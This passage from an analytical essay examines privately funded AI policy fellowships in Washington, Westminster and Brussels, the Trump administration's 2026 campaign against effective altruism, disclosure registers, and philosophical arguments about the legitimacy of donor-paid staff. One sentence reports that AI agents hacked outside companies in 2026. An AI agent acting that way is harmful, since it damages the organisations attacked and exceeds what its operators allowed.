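Cruz disliked the cooperation between the American and British AI safety institutes because he thought it would bring European regulation to the United States. But on 23 May 2025 the House China Committee (2025) announced that its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had asked the commerce secretary to expand the American institute's role. They wanted it to test China's most advanced models, compare them with American ones and help companies prevent the theft of their technology.

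Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi praised the institute's "unique technical expertise". A month later, the Commerce Department renamed the institute and gave it a new focus on national security, which was close to what the two had requested. Concern about China thus gave Republicans a reason to keep an institution that Biden had created.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

By September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies, including Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were calling for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. President Trump rejected the idea. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

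That week the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar in the administration, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to the movement. The administration's main policy argument was that the regulation these groups wanted would make the United States fall behind China.

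*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration's effort to present effective altruists as the enemy. The Pentagon's slogan appeared on the account of its chief technology officer, Michael. People outside the government also worked on the message. Curi and Caputo (*Scoop*, 2026) obtained a memo by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House, where the memo began circulating the week after the Pentagon's post. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Because the memo appeared after the post, it is poor evidence of who started the campaign.

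The technology industry has had a part in the administration's wider approach to AI. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) connects that approach with a durable alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley. The title refers to *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

Political groups probably paid for some similar attacks online. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had likely received money to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry and some attacking "AI doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. This doesn't show that any of them planned the administration's campaign.

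### Did the campaign affect any fellows?

No public evidence shows that the campaign affected a fellow, a host office or an appointment. Officials attacked a movement and its ideas. The memo's main target was Amodei, and its closest link to the fellowships was a reference to his sister Daniela, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to lead Open Philanthropy.

The administration could easily have found fellows if it had wanted to remove them. Horizon publishes its fellows' names, has alumni at the Pentagon, and was openly recruiting for executive branch posts in July 2026.

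Quieter effects would be hard to detect, because a hiring manager can reject a candidate without giving the real reason, and agencies don't publish lists of the fellows they take or turn down. The next Horizon fellows will look for hosts in April and May 2027. If far fewer than usual find posts in the executive branch, the campaign may be one reason, though budget cuts or a hiring freeze could have the same effect.

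The campaign could also make Republican offices in Congress more cautious about taking fellows, because a fellow from a programme that Open Philanthropy started is now a political risk for a member who wants to stay on good terms with the White House. Horizon has placed many fellows with Republicans, so it could lose many placements.

### An attack on wider public concern

Nolan and Forlini (*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026) argue that opponents of regulation are using effective altruism to discredit much broader public concern about AI before it leads to new laws. They report fears that the attacks could also destroy the emerging agreement on AI rules.

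Effective altruism is a convenient target. In a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, 70% of its members leaned left, 75% were white, 69% were male, and the average age was 32. Its concern for animals and for possible machine minds also strikes many people as strange. Criticism extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

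But many people outside the movement share its worry about AI. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought this was almost certain. In another poll, 60% of the electorate believed AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

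The White House memo was partly right about the history. Donors linked to effective altruism have funded AI safety work for years, and some of that money helped people who worry about catastrophe to be heard in Washington. The funding doesn't make the worry mistaken, and voters may have come to it in other ways, including through the AI companies' own warnings.

Nolan and Forlini also suggest that the campaign may be backfiring, because hostility to AI seems to have grown since it began. The poll they cite can't show this because Politico published it on 16 September, only a day or two after the Pentagon's post, so it mostly measured what Americans already thought.

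## How have Britain and the European Union differed?

The American dispute is mostly about privately paid people who work inside public offices, while Britain and the European Union have relied more on other arrangements. In Westminster, donors linked to effective altruism paid the staff of a cross-party group of legislators. The British government also hired AI safety researchers at public expense. In Brussels, a fellowship funded mainly by Coefficient Giving places people in think tanks, and some of them later get government jobs.

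### A parliamentary group for future generations

An all-party parliamentary group is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject. It has no formal powers or funding, so charities or companies often pay for its secretariat, the staff who organise its events and write its papers. Students at Cambridge University set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017 with help from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER, the group had 18 members when it launched the following January, including Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal.

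Students and volunteers ran the APPG for Future Generations until March 2019, when Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over, sharing about one full-time job. Hilton had been a civil servant for five years and had founded Effective Altruism London. In its first impact report, the group named the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders. The secretariat cost £38,000 for the 15 months to May 2020 and £63,500 for the next 13, which together is roughly the annual salary Horizon now pays one standard fellow.

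The staff did much the same work for members as a fellow does for a congressional office. *Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) describes how they drafted speaking notes and an opinion article for the MP Wera Hobhouse, and contacted the minister's office before a debate she had secured. They also helped Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, redraft a bill on the wellbeing of future generations so that it would appeal to Conservatives. Bird had planned such a bill before the group had any paid staff, so they were giving free help to an ally, which fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying. The secretariat insisted that it was not a lobby group, because it gave non-partisan support to any interested parliamentarian. But by its own estimate, campaigns took up 35% of staff time in 2020–21, more than research or events.

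Brian and Hilton thought the group was achieving a major policy success for every £35,000 it spent. They counted three successes: a House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, a government promise to review how it assessed risks, and a Scottish plan for a commissioner to represent future generations.

### Did the group bring about the Lords inquiry?

In its first impact report, the group claimed that it had "successfully led to" the inquiry, working with Rees and supported by 16 other members. It also said that nobody else was calling for a general investigation of how Britain managed risks. Rees had supported the group from the start and was its sponsoring peer, so its staff were well placed to help him.

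The official record suggests that Rees and the pandemic mattered more than the group. In April 2020 the Lords committee that chooses inquiries paused its usual process because of COVID-19, as its chair recalled in the House of Lords' *Liaison Committee Report Debate* (2021). On 17 June it was still only scoping Rees's proposal. When Rees presented the idea on 13 July, he began with COVID-19 and complained that the national risk register had put deaths from a new virus at up to 100. He told the committee that 21 peers were interested but did not mention the group, according to the transcript in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020). He had only a few minutes, so the omission proves little. The group probably helped to gather support for a proposal that already had a distinguished sponsor and very good timing.

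In December 2021 the peers conducting the inquiry concluded that Britain's risk management was "deficient and too inflexible", as reported in Research Professional News' *Lords committee says UK should become better at anticipating*.

Hilton reviewed progress four years later in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), a forum post published under a username. The government now assessed some risks over five years instead of two, and seemed to rely less on misleading worst-case scenarios. But its spending rules hadn't changed, and the public risk register still left out very unlikely disasters such as supervolcanoes. Scotland had no commissioner and seemed unlikely to get one soon.

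Hilton lowered his estimates accordingly. In 2021 he and Brian had credited the group with 85% of the outside work behind the government's promise to review its risk assessment. He now gave it 50% for that promise and the Lords inquiry together, because other organisations had pressed the government to act on the recommendations. For Scotland he cut the figure from 95% to 45%, though he still thought there was a 95% chance that the Scottish plan would not have happened without the group. Both Scottish figures can be right if every organisation's contribution was necessary, but an outsider cannot check them. Even so, checking after five years whether a promise was kept is more informative than counting how many alumni still work in policy.

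The group also depended heavily on whoever was running it. When Baylon replaced Hilton, its work shifted towards defence and Ukraine, and Hilton suspects that effective altruist funders may for a while have paid for work that did not closely match their interests. In early 2024 Baylon went to the United States because of a family emergency. The group had no money for a replacement and lost its registration in March. It returned in November 2025.

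### Researchers on the public payroll

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of public money. It renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its researchers are on public salaries, the arrangement that Horizon's founder called ideal for Washington.

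In Britain, hiring people concerned with catastrophic risk directly into government did not prevent complaints about effective altruism. In its October 2023 investigation of Horizon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico claimed that researchers affiliated with the movement "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but gave no names or numbers to support this.

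Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens, reported that David Krueger, one of only two "expert researchers" the taskforce listed, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies and had mentored people for 80,000 Hours. Paul Christiano, who later joined the American AI Safety Institute, was also part of the taskforce. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which the British government chose as a partner for its AI Safety Summit.

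The Citizens' other main examples were ties to Google. The founders of DeepMind, which Google owns, had invested in a company co-founded by Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Google had given $10 million since 2016 to the research institute that Yoshua Bengio, another member of the taskforce, had founded in Montreal. The article shows that people close to effective altruism held influential positions, but not that they dominated. The taskforce tested models and advised ministers, who remained responsible for regulation.

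The department didn't reply to Byline Times's questions, including one about whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The closest thing to an answer was a promise in the taskforce's first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on later jobs. That promise didn't cover what conflicts officials found or how they handled them.

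A researcher on a public salary clearly works for the government. No donor can end the job by withdrawing a grant, and a minister answers to Parliament for the institute's work.

Researchers paid by the state still have their shares, past grants, friendships and beliefs. The government can also still work with an organisation that one of its advisers runs, as it did with Christiano's. Donors can influence whom the state hires without paying any salaries, because a government that wants people who can test AI for catastrophic dangers has to recruit from a fairly small field, and Open Philanthropy had been funding that field for years.

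Later jobs are a further problem, because a salary from the taxpayer doesn't prevent someone in government from thinking about a future employer. In 2025 Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the taskforce, sought advice on a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic from ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on such appointments (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, 2025).

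### Talos and the Brussels think tanks

Cillian Crosson founded Training for Good in 2021 through Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. Training for Good created the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which at one point paid fellows €2,000 a month during their placements, according to *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*. The organisation later split in two, and one half became the Talos Network, which renamed the programme the Talos Fellowship.

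About 50 people a year take part in the Talos Network's fellowship. They spend eight weeks in an online reading group with guest speakers, then a week in Brussels meeting officials, think tank directors and policy staff from AI companies. The strongest fellows go on to paid placements of four to six months. The hosts listed in Talos's fundraising appeal are nearly all think tanks and campaigning organisations, including the Centre for European Policy Studies and the Future of Life Institute; the main exception is the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. A six-month junior placement costs about €20,000. For 2026, Talos planned a programme for people with at least ten years' experience, with 12-month placements costing €50,000 each.

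A Talos fellow therefore usually learns the work outside government and joins a public body later, if at all, as an ordinary employee. Horizon can also place its fellows directly in government.

Talos would like to do more of that, but thinks its funding is holding it back. Most of its money has come from Coefficient Giving through Good Ventures. Public institutions and some think tanks may be reluctant to take a fellow whose salary comes entirely from one American donor, or their internal rules may prevent it. Talos was therefore trying to raise €200,000 of its planned €2.5 million budget for 2026 from other donors, to fund placements in European government institutions. It says it is still testing how much the source of the money matters. An earlier public appeal, which Conrad describes in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, raised nothing.

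So European hosts may already be informally applying a test that American critics want to make mandatory. A donor who provides most of a programme's money can help it grow quickly, as Good Ventures did with Horizon, but relying so heavily on one donor may keep the programme's fellows out of the offices where they most want to work.

Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles that directly contribute to AI policy and safety. Some work at the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most advanced models, and others at the British institute. In a 2025 survey of AI safety organisations by 80,000 Hours, Talos ranked second as a source of policy talent. This shows that employers in the field value its fellows, but many of those employers have similar aims to Talos and share some of its funders.

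Like Horizon's career figures, the 70% has no comparison group. A reader of the appeal asked whether Talos fellows reduce the risk from AI more than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs, a question Talos had not listed among its uncertainties. Its goals for 2030 were more modest than the 70% might suggest. It hoped to have trained more than 400 people, moved at least 200 into AI policy careers and seen at least ten reach highly significant roles. Ten is only one in 40 of those trained, though many of them would still be early in their careers.

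### What would each register reveal?

Unlike American rules on fellows, Westminster's rules can identify the donor behind a parliamentary group's secretariat. When the future generations group began, the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), revised slightly in 2017, required groups to register any outside source of more than £1,500 a year in money or services. If a donor paid another organisation to provide the secretariat, the group had to explain that too. In a recent example from mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026), the entry for a group on women in the criminal justice system showed that a charity, Women in Prison, ran the group's secretariat with money from two named foundations, and put the value at between £6,001 and £7,500.

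This works best when a donor pays specifically for the secretariat. If a charity paid for it from general funds instead, the 2015 guide required the charity to name only commercial donors that had given more than £5,000 in a year, so a private foundation could go unnamed. When the named donor is a fund that passes on other people's money, as the Long-Term Future Fund does, the register may not show who originally gave the money.

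MPs tightened the rules on all-party parliamentary groups in 2023 because they feared that companies or hostile states were using the groups to buy access. The House of Commons Committee on Standards warned in *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) that the groups could become "the next great parliamentary scandal". Foreign governments may no longer provide or pay for a secretariat, and groups that receive more than £1,500 a year in outside benefits must publish an annual report. Nearly 300 groups disappeared when the new rules took effect, according to Byline Times' *Nearly 300 Parliamentary Lobby Groups Disappear After New Rules on Foreign Funding* (2024). The future generations group lost its registration in the same month, but Hilton blames a lack of staff. An American foundation can still pay for a secretariat because it is neither a company nor a foreign government.

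The House of Commons Committee on Standards also recommended that nobody working for an outside secretariat should have a parliamentary pass, which gives easy access to the building. Some groups had been getting passes for their staff through a friendly MP. The future generations group listed parliamentary passes among its administrative tasks in 2019–20 but did not say who received them.

A different register covers people who work for an individual MP and hold a parliamentary pass. They have to declare other paid work that benefits from their access to Parliament, as well as gifts and benefits above a set value. An adviser whose salary came from a programme like Horizon would probably have to name the programme, but not its donors. The MP would also have to register the free help if its value was above a threshold.

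The EU Transparency Register mainly lists organisations that try to influence EU policy. They must join before they can do certain things, such as meet a European commissioner. Think tanks and charities on the register must name any funder that provides more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their budget. The register does not cover officials of the EU institutions. Members of the European Parliament separately declare outside support for their work, including staff, and who provides it.

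| Where the outside-funded adviser works | Adviser's name | Who pays | The payer's donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat of a Westminster group | Not required | Yes, above £1,500 a year | Yes, if they fund the secretariat itself |
| An MP's office, with a pass | Yes | Yes, above a threshold | No |
| A Brussels think tank | Not usually | Only if the payer provides over 10% of the think tank's budget | Only if the payer is also registered |
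| The office of a member of the European Parliament | Not required | Yes, in the member's declaration | No |

A €20,000 Talos placement would exceed the 10% threshold only if the host think tank had an annual budget below €200,000 and counted a salary paid by Talos as a contribution. If Talos joined the register, it would have to name its main American funder, but an organisation that trains people without lobbying may not need to join. For now, the public learns about these placements largely from hosts that choose to disclose them. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* names the fellows and states that Talos pays for their placements.

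## Is privately financed staffing of government legitimate?

Even a lawful, well-intentioned practice is illegitimate if the people who must live under the resulting laws have good reason to object to how officials made them. Critics of privately paid fellows make three such complaints, often without distinguishing them: the public can't see who is influencing a law, rich people get more say than everyone else, and one outlook crowds out others. Publishing the donors' names would address only the secrecy. Defenders reply that elected members choose and control their fellows, that company lobbyists would otherwise fill the gap, and that future people need someone to speak for them. These replies have some force, but none fully answers the complaint about wealth.

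### One bill, three complaints

Suppose a senator wants companies to get a government licence before they train the most advanced AI models. Nobody in the office understands the technology, so the senator takes on a fellow for a year to write the first draft of the bill. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophe pays for the fellow through a placement programme. The fellow has to propose how powerful a model must be before its developer needs a licence, and whether the required tests should cover discrimination as well as help with making bioweapons. The senator can change any part of the draft.

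Suppose the senator publishes everything, including the fellow's salary, the original donor and every draft. This would help indirectly by letting journalists look for bias and voters object. But the foundation could still give a senator a year of expert labour, which a citizen with $50 to spare can't do. The fellow would also still be the only person in the office who can explain the choice of threshold.

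Former congressman David Skaggs complained about secrecy. Deborah Raji feared that Congress would neglect present harms, and disclosing every donor's name might not have eased that fear.

### Private money for public purposes

In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* (2016), the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich objects to foundations as institutions because they have little accountability, can follow a donor's preferences forever and receive generous tax subsidies. If a donor's tax deduction is worth 30 cents on the dollar, for example, the public pays $39,000 of a fellow's $130,000 salary but has no say in what the fellow works on.

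Reich nevertheless thinks foundations can earn a place in a democracy by experimenting with social policy over a long period. This defence suits the first fellowship better than the later ones. In 2021 it was unclear whether technical people with a few weeks' training would be very useful in policy jobs, and Open Philanthropy paid to find out. An experiment should produce results that help the public decide whether to take the programme over, but these programmes have mostly published figures about careers. The licensing bill isn't an experiment either, since it would bind every developer in the country.

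Restricting foundations could also make matters worse. *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, argues that rich individuals are more out of place in a democracy than foundations are, because they don't have to disclose what they do and aren't subject to the lobbying limits that apply to foundations. Horizon's funding supports the point about disclosure, since its foundation funding is disclosed but the donors behind many later gifts are not.

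Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, is more concerned with power. Her article *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) argues that the influence of the rich can be undemocratic even when their motives are public-spirited and even when the money bypasses formal political institutions. In an interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics (*Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022), she gives the example of the Gates Foundation, which offered grants to states applying for federal education money if they could show that they shared its priorities for reform. Perhaps nobody involved was selfish, and the officials presumably wanted better schools, but rich people's preferences still helped to decide education policy.

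A fellowship has weaker conditions than that. The senator doesn't have to promise to support licensing, but can't exchange the AI fellow for a housing expert.

Some critics question the donors' motives. In the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) charges that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Saunders-Hastings's objection applies equally to a donor who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe and has nothing to gain.

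She also worries about paternalism, by which she means trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. Gifts in kind can be paternalistic when the giver doesn't trust the recipient with cash. A fellow is a gift in kind, and the donors think Congress is badly prepared for AI. But Saunders-Hastings makes an exception for cases where cash wouldn't buy what the recipient wants, such as vaccines in a country where they are scarce. AI specialists willing to work for a senator are also scarce, and the ethics rules stop a donor from giving the office money to hire one. If the senator asked for help with AI, the charge of paternalism is fairly weak. It would be stronger if the office began to avoid positions for fear of losing next year's fellow.

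One of her proposed reforms would allow a tax deduction only for charitable gifts with no restrictions on their use. This would do little here, because a donor who can choose a recipient that already works on what the donor cares about, or help to start one, has little need to attach conditions. Good Ventures' $11.8 million gift to Horizon was for general support, so it would probably have qualified, but Horizon already specialised in the technologies Good Ventures cared about.

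Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University, asks which decisions private donors should leave to the public. In *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it* (2022), he says he treats philanthropy as a political phenomenon first. Saunders-Hastings, in *Critical Dialogue* (2023), where the two review each other's books, quotes his principle that "major social outcomes must issue from collectively authorized decisions" to be fully legitimate. On his view, matters of basic justice therefore belong to public institutions, even if a private provider would do the job well, but donors may pay for things that justice doesn't require and for groups that spread ideas.

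The licensing bill passes this test in one sense, because it becomes law only if Congress and the president approve it. But the foundation is paying for part of the process that makes the collective decision. That is more serious than paying a think tank to publish an argument for licensing, which a senator can ignore and anyone else can read and answer.

Even for groups that spread ideas, Lechterman wants to limit the advantage of the rich. He would give every citizen vouchers of equal value to donate, stop such groups from accepting cash, and charge people a rising price for extra vouchers. If the first extra $100 voucher cost $100 and each one after that cost a dollar more than the last, one donor would have to spend about $974,000 to pay a $130,000 salary, and about $8.5 billion to pay a hundred such salaries. But 1,300 citizens could pay for one fellow by giving a free $100 voucher each.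 If fellowships came under such a scheme, a programme would need many supporters and could hardly start with one couple's money.

Funding from many small donors wouldn't remove every objection. Saunders-Hastings thinks that they can also exercise control at the expense of the people their money affects. If 1,300 supporters of strict AI rules paid for the fellow, a small developer who might need a licence would have no more say than before.

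Saunders-Hastings also questions how well Lechterman's principle works in an imperfect democracy. Where powerful economic interests have captured public institutions, private giving may take little real control away from citizens. Lechterman answers that private bodies that step in for a failing government take on democratic duties. They should give the people they affect a say and some oversight, and treat the arrangement as temporary. Horizon's founder hopes fellowships like his will become unnecessary, which meets the last condition in principle, but Horizon's small first board did not provide that kind of oversight.

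### Who studies existential risk

The best-known criticism from inside the field is about its outlook rather than its funding. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp first made it in *Democratising Risk* (2021), when Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two of the main institutions they were criticising.

In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (which aims for the largest possible sum of wellbeing) and transhumanism (which values the development of beings beyond present humans). They think few people hold all three views. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. Oddly, the approach's original definition of existential catastrophe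 includes not only extinction but also a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress.

Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of its funding. Cremer and Kemp point out that its scholars are deliberately gaining influence over governments, so their unusual views are not as harmless as they would be if they only wrote papers.

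Their argument matters most for the options a legislator sees. Cremer and Kemp complain that *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known book on existential risk, rates AI as the largest danger of the next century but recommends research into safe advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. A report by a British think tank then repeated this advice to policymakers. The fellow's bill rests on a similar assumption, because a licence implies that someone should build the technology if they meet the conditions. A person with other values might have drafted a moratorium, or a law putting the largest systems under public control. The senator may never hear about these options from a fellow who doesn't take them seriously.

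They also fear that the prospect of extinction could justify excessive powers. Their main precedent is nuclear weapons, which led the United States to let the president alone order an attack and to build up great secrecy around the military. The fellow could create the same problem by giving a licensing agency emergency powers and letting it keep its reasons secret.

Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies to consider policies before a wider pool of citizens approves them. They argue that this would make decisions better as well as fairer, citing research in which diverse groups of problem-solvers did better than less diverse groups whose members were individually more accurate. Assemblies can't draft every bill, but a hundred randomly chosen people could hear the arguments for licences, a moratorium and no new law before the senator chose between them.

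Their criticism applies better to some remedies than to the worry. They accept that many moral theories treat extinction as terrible, and a senator can want to prevent mass death without being a transhumanist or a utilitarian. Polls show that the fear extends well beyond an elite, and fellows seem to hold a range of views. Almost any group of experts with power would fail Landemore's test, including the lawyers who already write most bills.

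The advice available to a senator who wants to check the fellow's work is better evidence of crowding out. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee in 2023. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, also supported licensing, and a 2020 Open Philanthropy grant had specifically funded his work. An aide who called both organisations for a second opinion might have thought that two independent experts agreed with the fellow. They may have reached their views independently, but the same donor had helped to pay for all three. Disclosure would have helped the aide notice this, but someone would still have had to find an expert who disagreed.

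### Does the host's consent settle the matter?

Voters don't elect a senator's aides, but few people think this makes the aides' work illegitimate. The senator appoints them, tells them what to do and answers for the result at the next election. A fellow works on the same terms. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich told Politico that the senator "is the decider" of the policy he pursues. A senator can reject a fellow's draft or end the placement, and even a draft the senator likes must get through committees, both chambers and the president. Lobbyists are already allowed to offer senators legislative text, and it would be strange to object more to a fellow, who at least works under the senator's supervision.

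The best defence of the fellowships is that the senator accepts the fellow freely, which rules out the idea that a donor secretly writes the law. This defence is weaker if the office could not have afforded anyone else. An office with no spare money would probably also accept a free expert on housing or farm policy, so its consent shows only that an AI fellow is better than nobody. The donor has decided which subject gets the extra attention, much as Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying predicts.

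One way to judge the consent is to ask whom the senator would hire if given $130,000 of public money to hire anyone. If the senator would still choose an AI specialist, as one already planning a licensing law probably would, the donor has relieved a shortage without changing the office's priorities. If the senator would have hired a housing expert, the donor's priorities have replaced those of an elected official. This is the case when an office starts working on AI because a fellow is available.

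Senators also need knowledge to control a fellow's work. A senator can easily tell whether a draft would license too few companies to satisfy voters, but can't easily tell whether its technical threshold would miss the most dangerous models. The right to dismiss the fellow is of limited use if the senator can't recognise bad advice and has nobody to replace the fellow.

Congress could avoid this dependence, because it sets its own budget. Lechterman similarly suggests, in his review of Saunders-Hastings's book, that if voters and their representatives choose not to pay for something, they may have accepted that philanthropists will. Saunders-Hastings replies that decisions by elected officials can't settle the objections of people whom philanthropy affects, especially when the political system represents them badly. Her reply seems right in the fellow's case. The senator's consent authorises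 the fellow to work in the office, but it doesn't give the small developer or the victim of a biased algorithm an equal chance to place a fellow there.

### Company lobbyists and the size of the gift

Turning the fellow away wouldn't make the senator's sources of advice more equal, because companies would still send lobbyists and have far more money than any placement programme. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices need their own technical experts largely so that they are not "overpowered by corporate lobbying". On this view, private funding can make influence less unequal overall by paying for advice that no company would provide. Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*, another reply to Reich, adds that foundations may increase pluralism and have had a major role in many campaigns that profoundly affected American life.

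How much a fellow offsets company lobbying depends on the issue. A fellow who supports controls on chip exports gives a senator a view that Nvidia's lobbyists won't. On licensing, however, OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress in 2023 for much the same thing as experts whom Open Philanthropy had funded. A fellow who shared their view would have strengthened that side, while small developers who feared the cost of a licence would have needed help more.

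Defenders also point out that donors give little compared with what the government spends. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a common version of this argument, which compares the $16 billion that the top 50 American donors gave in 2024 with a federal budget of almost $7 trillion. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that philanthropists are about to replace the government, but staffing is unusually cheap. One fellow's salary, about one part in 54 million of the budget, may pay for most of the technical work on a bill that governs a whole industry.

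The danger from lobbyists is a good reason for senators to have expert staff, and an equally good reason for the public to pay for them. It therefore justifies private funding only while public funding is lacking.

### Speaking for people who can't vote

A longtermist donor can also claim to act on behalf of future people, a defence companies can't plausibly use. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill argue that future people will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one but have essentially no political representation. Elected officials usually look two to five years ahead, and estimates of what a law will cost rarely extend beyond a decade. John and MacAskill attribute this short-termism to poor information about the future, ordinary human impatience and partiality, and institutions that reward quick results.

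If democracy means giving a say to everyone a decision affects, today's elections already leave out most of those people. A donor who pays someone to think about the people left out could be correcting an inequality. High-stakes instrumentalism, a philosophical position, goes further and permits undemocratic procedures where they are needed to avoid very serious errors, which would certainly include an AI catastrophe.

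Future people can't choose, instruct or dismiss anyone who claims to represent them. Suppose one fellow supports licensing because it might prevent extinction, and another opposes it because slower progress would delay cures for diseases. Both can sincerely claim to speak for future people, who can't tell a senator which fellow to believe. In practice, the donor who pays for the fellow chooses between them. A civil rights group can also misrepresent the people it speaks for, but those people can object.

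John and MacAskill take capture seriously in their own proposals. They would create public research institutions whose staff are not chosen by politicians, and require officials to publish the long-term effects of important legislation. They also propose a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years and might earn as much as national legislators, partly to protect them from interest groups.

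John and MacAskill's most speculative idea is an upper house of the legislature devoted to future people, whose members would also be chosen at random. Their pensions would depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later. John and MacAskill accept that strong institutions of this kind may not yet be able to survive. Israel had a commissioner for future generations only from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary's lasted from 2008 to 2012.

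None of these proposals relies on donors paying legislators' staff. John and MacAskill's best American precedent, the Office of Technology Assessment, was also publicly funded. It produced 750 studies for Congress before it closed in 1995, and 91% of congressional staff in one survey rated its reports as useful or very useful. According to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

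Donors can answer that such institutions don't exist in Washington today, and that a catastrophe might come before they do. A commenter on *High stakes instrumentalism and billionaire philanthropy*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests that the objection to billionaires' control still stands if a more democratic arrangement would also prevent the serious errors. One such arrangement is a fund that the law dedicates to a particular cause but that the public controls within those limits. For instance, donors could pay into a fund for experts on catastrophic risk, and a bipartisan committee could choose the experts and assign them to offices.

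The interests of future people give a donor a strong reason to argue publicly for licensing, and legislators a strong reason to listen, but they don't excuse the donor from persuading present voters, who would bear the law's burdens. A fellow whom the senator freely accepts and supervises already has the senator's authority. Claiming to speak for future people adds nothing to that authority and can't replace it if the senator has lost control of the work.

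### The same bill with four payers

If the fellow, the senator and the draft stay the same and only the payer changes, we can separate objections to private money from objections to a particular donor. Secrecy depends mostly on how the money is given, since any of the three private payers below could give openly or through a donor-advised fund.

| Who pays | Does private wealth buy extra influence? | Financial stake in the bill | What the draft may neglect |
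|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist donor | Yes | None, unless the donor has invested in AI | Present harms, or a moratorium |
| AI company | Yes | Large | Costs to competitors and the public |
| Civil rights foundation | Yes | Usually none | Rare catastrophes |
| The Treasury | Not directly | None beyond the cost to the public | Whatever the available experts neglect |

An AI company that paid for a fellow would have a conflict of interest that most people would recognise. It could gain from a threshold that its rivals can't afford to meet, or from tests that it already passes. The Senate's rules would bar a fellow paid mainly by the company from working on the bill, although companies have contributed to fellowships through a pool. The argument about lobbyists wouldn't support the company's funding either, since the fellow would be giving the senator another version of the company's view. The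 senator's consent would count for as much as before, but most people would not find it sufficient. That suggests consent isn't quite sufficient for the longtermist donor either, and that the donor's funding seems acceptable partly because the donor has no profit motive.

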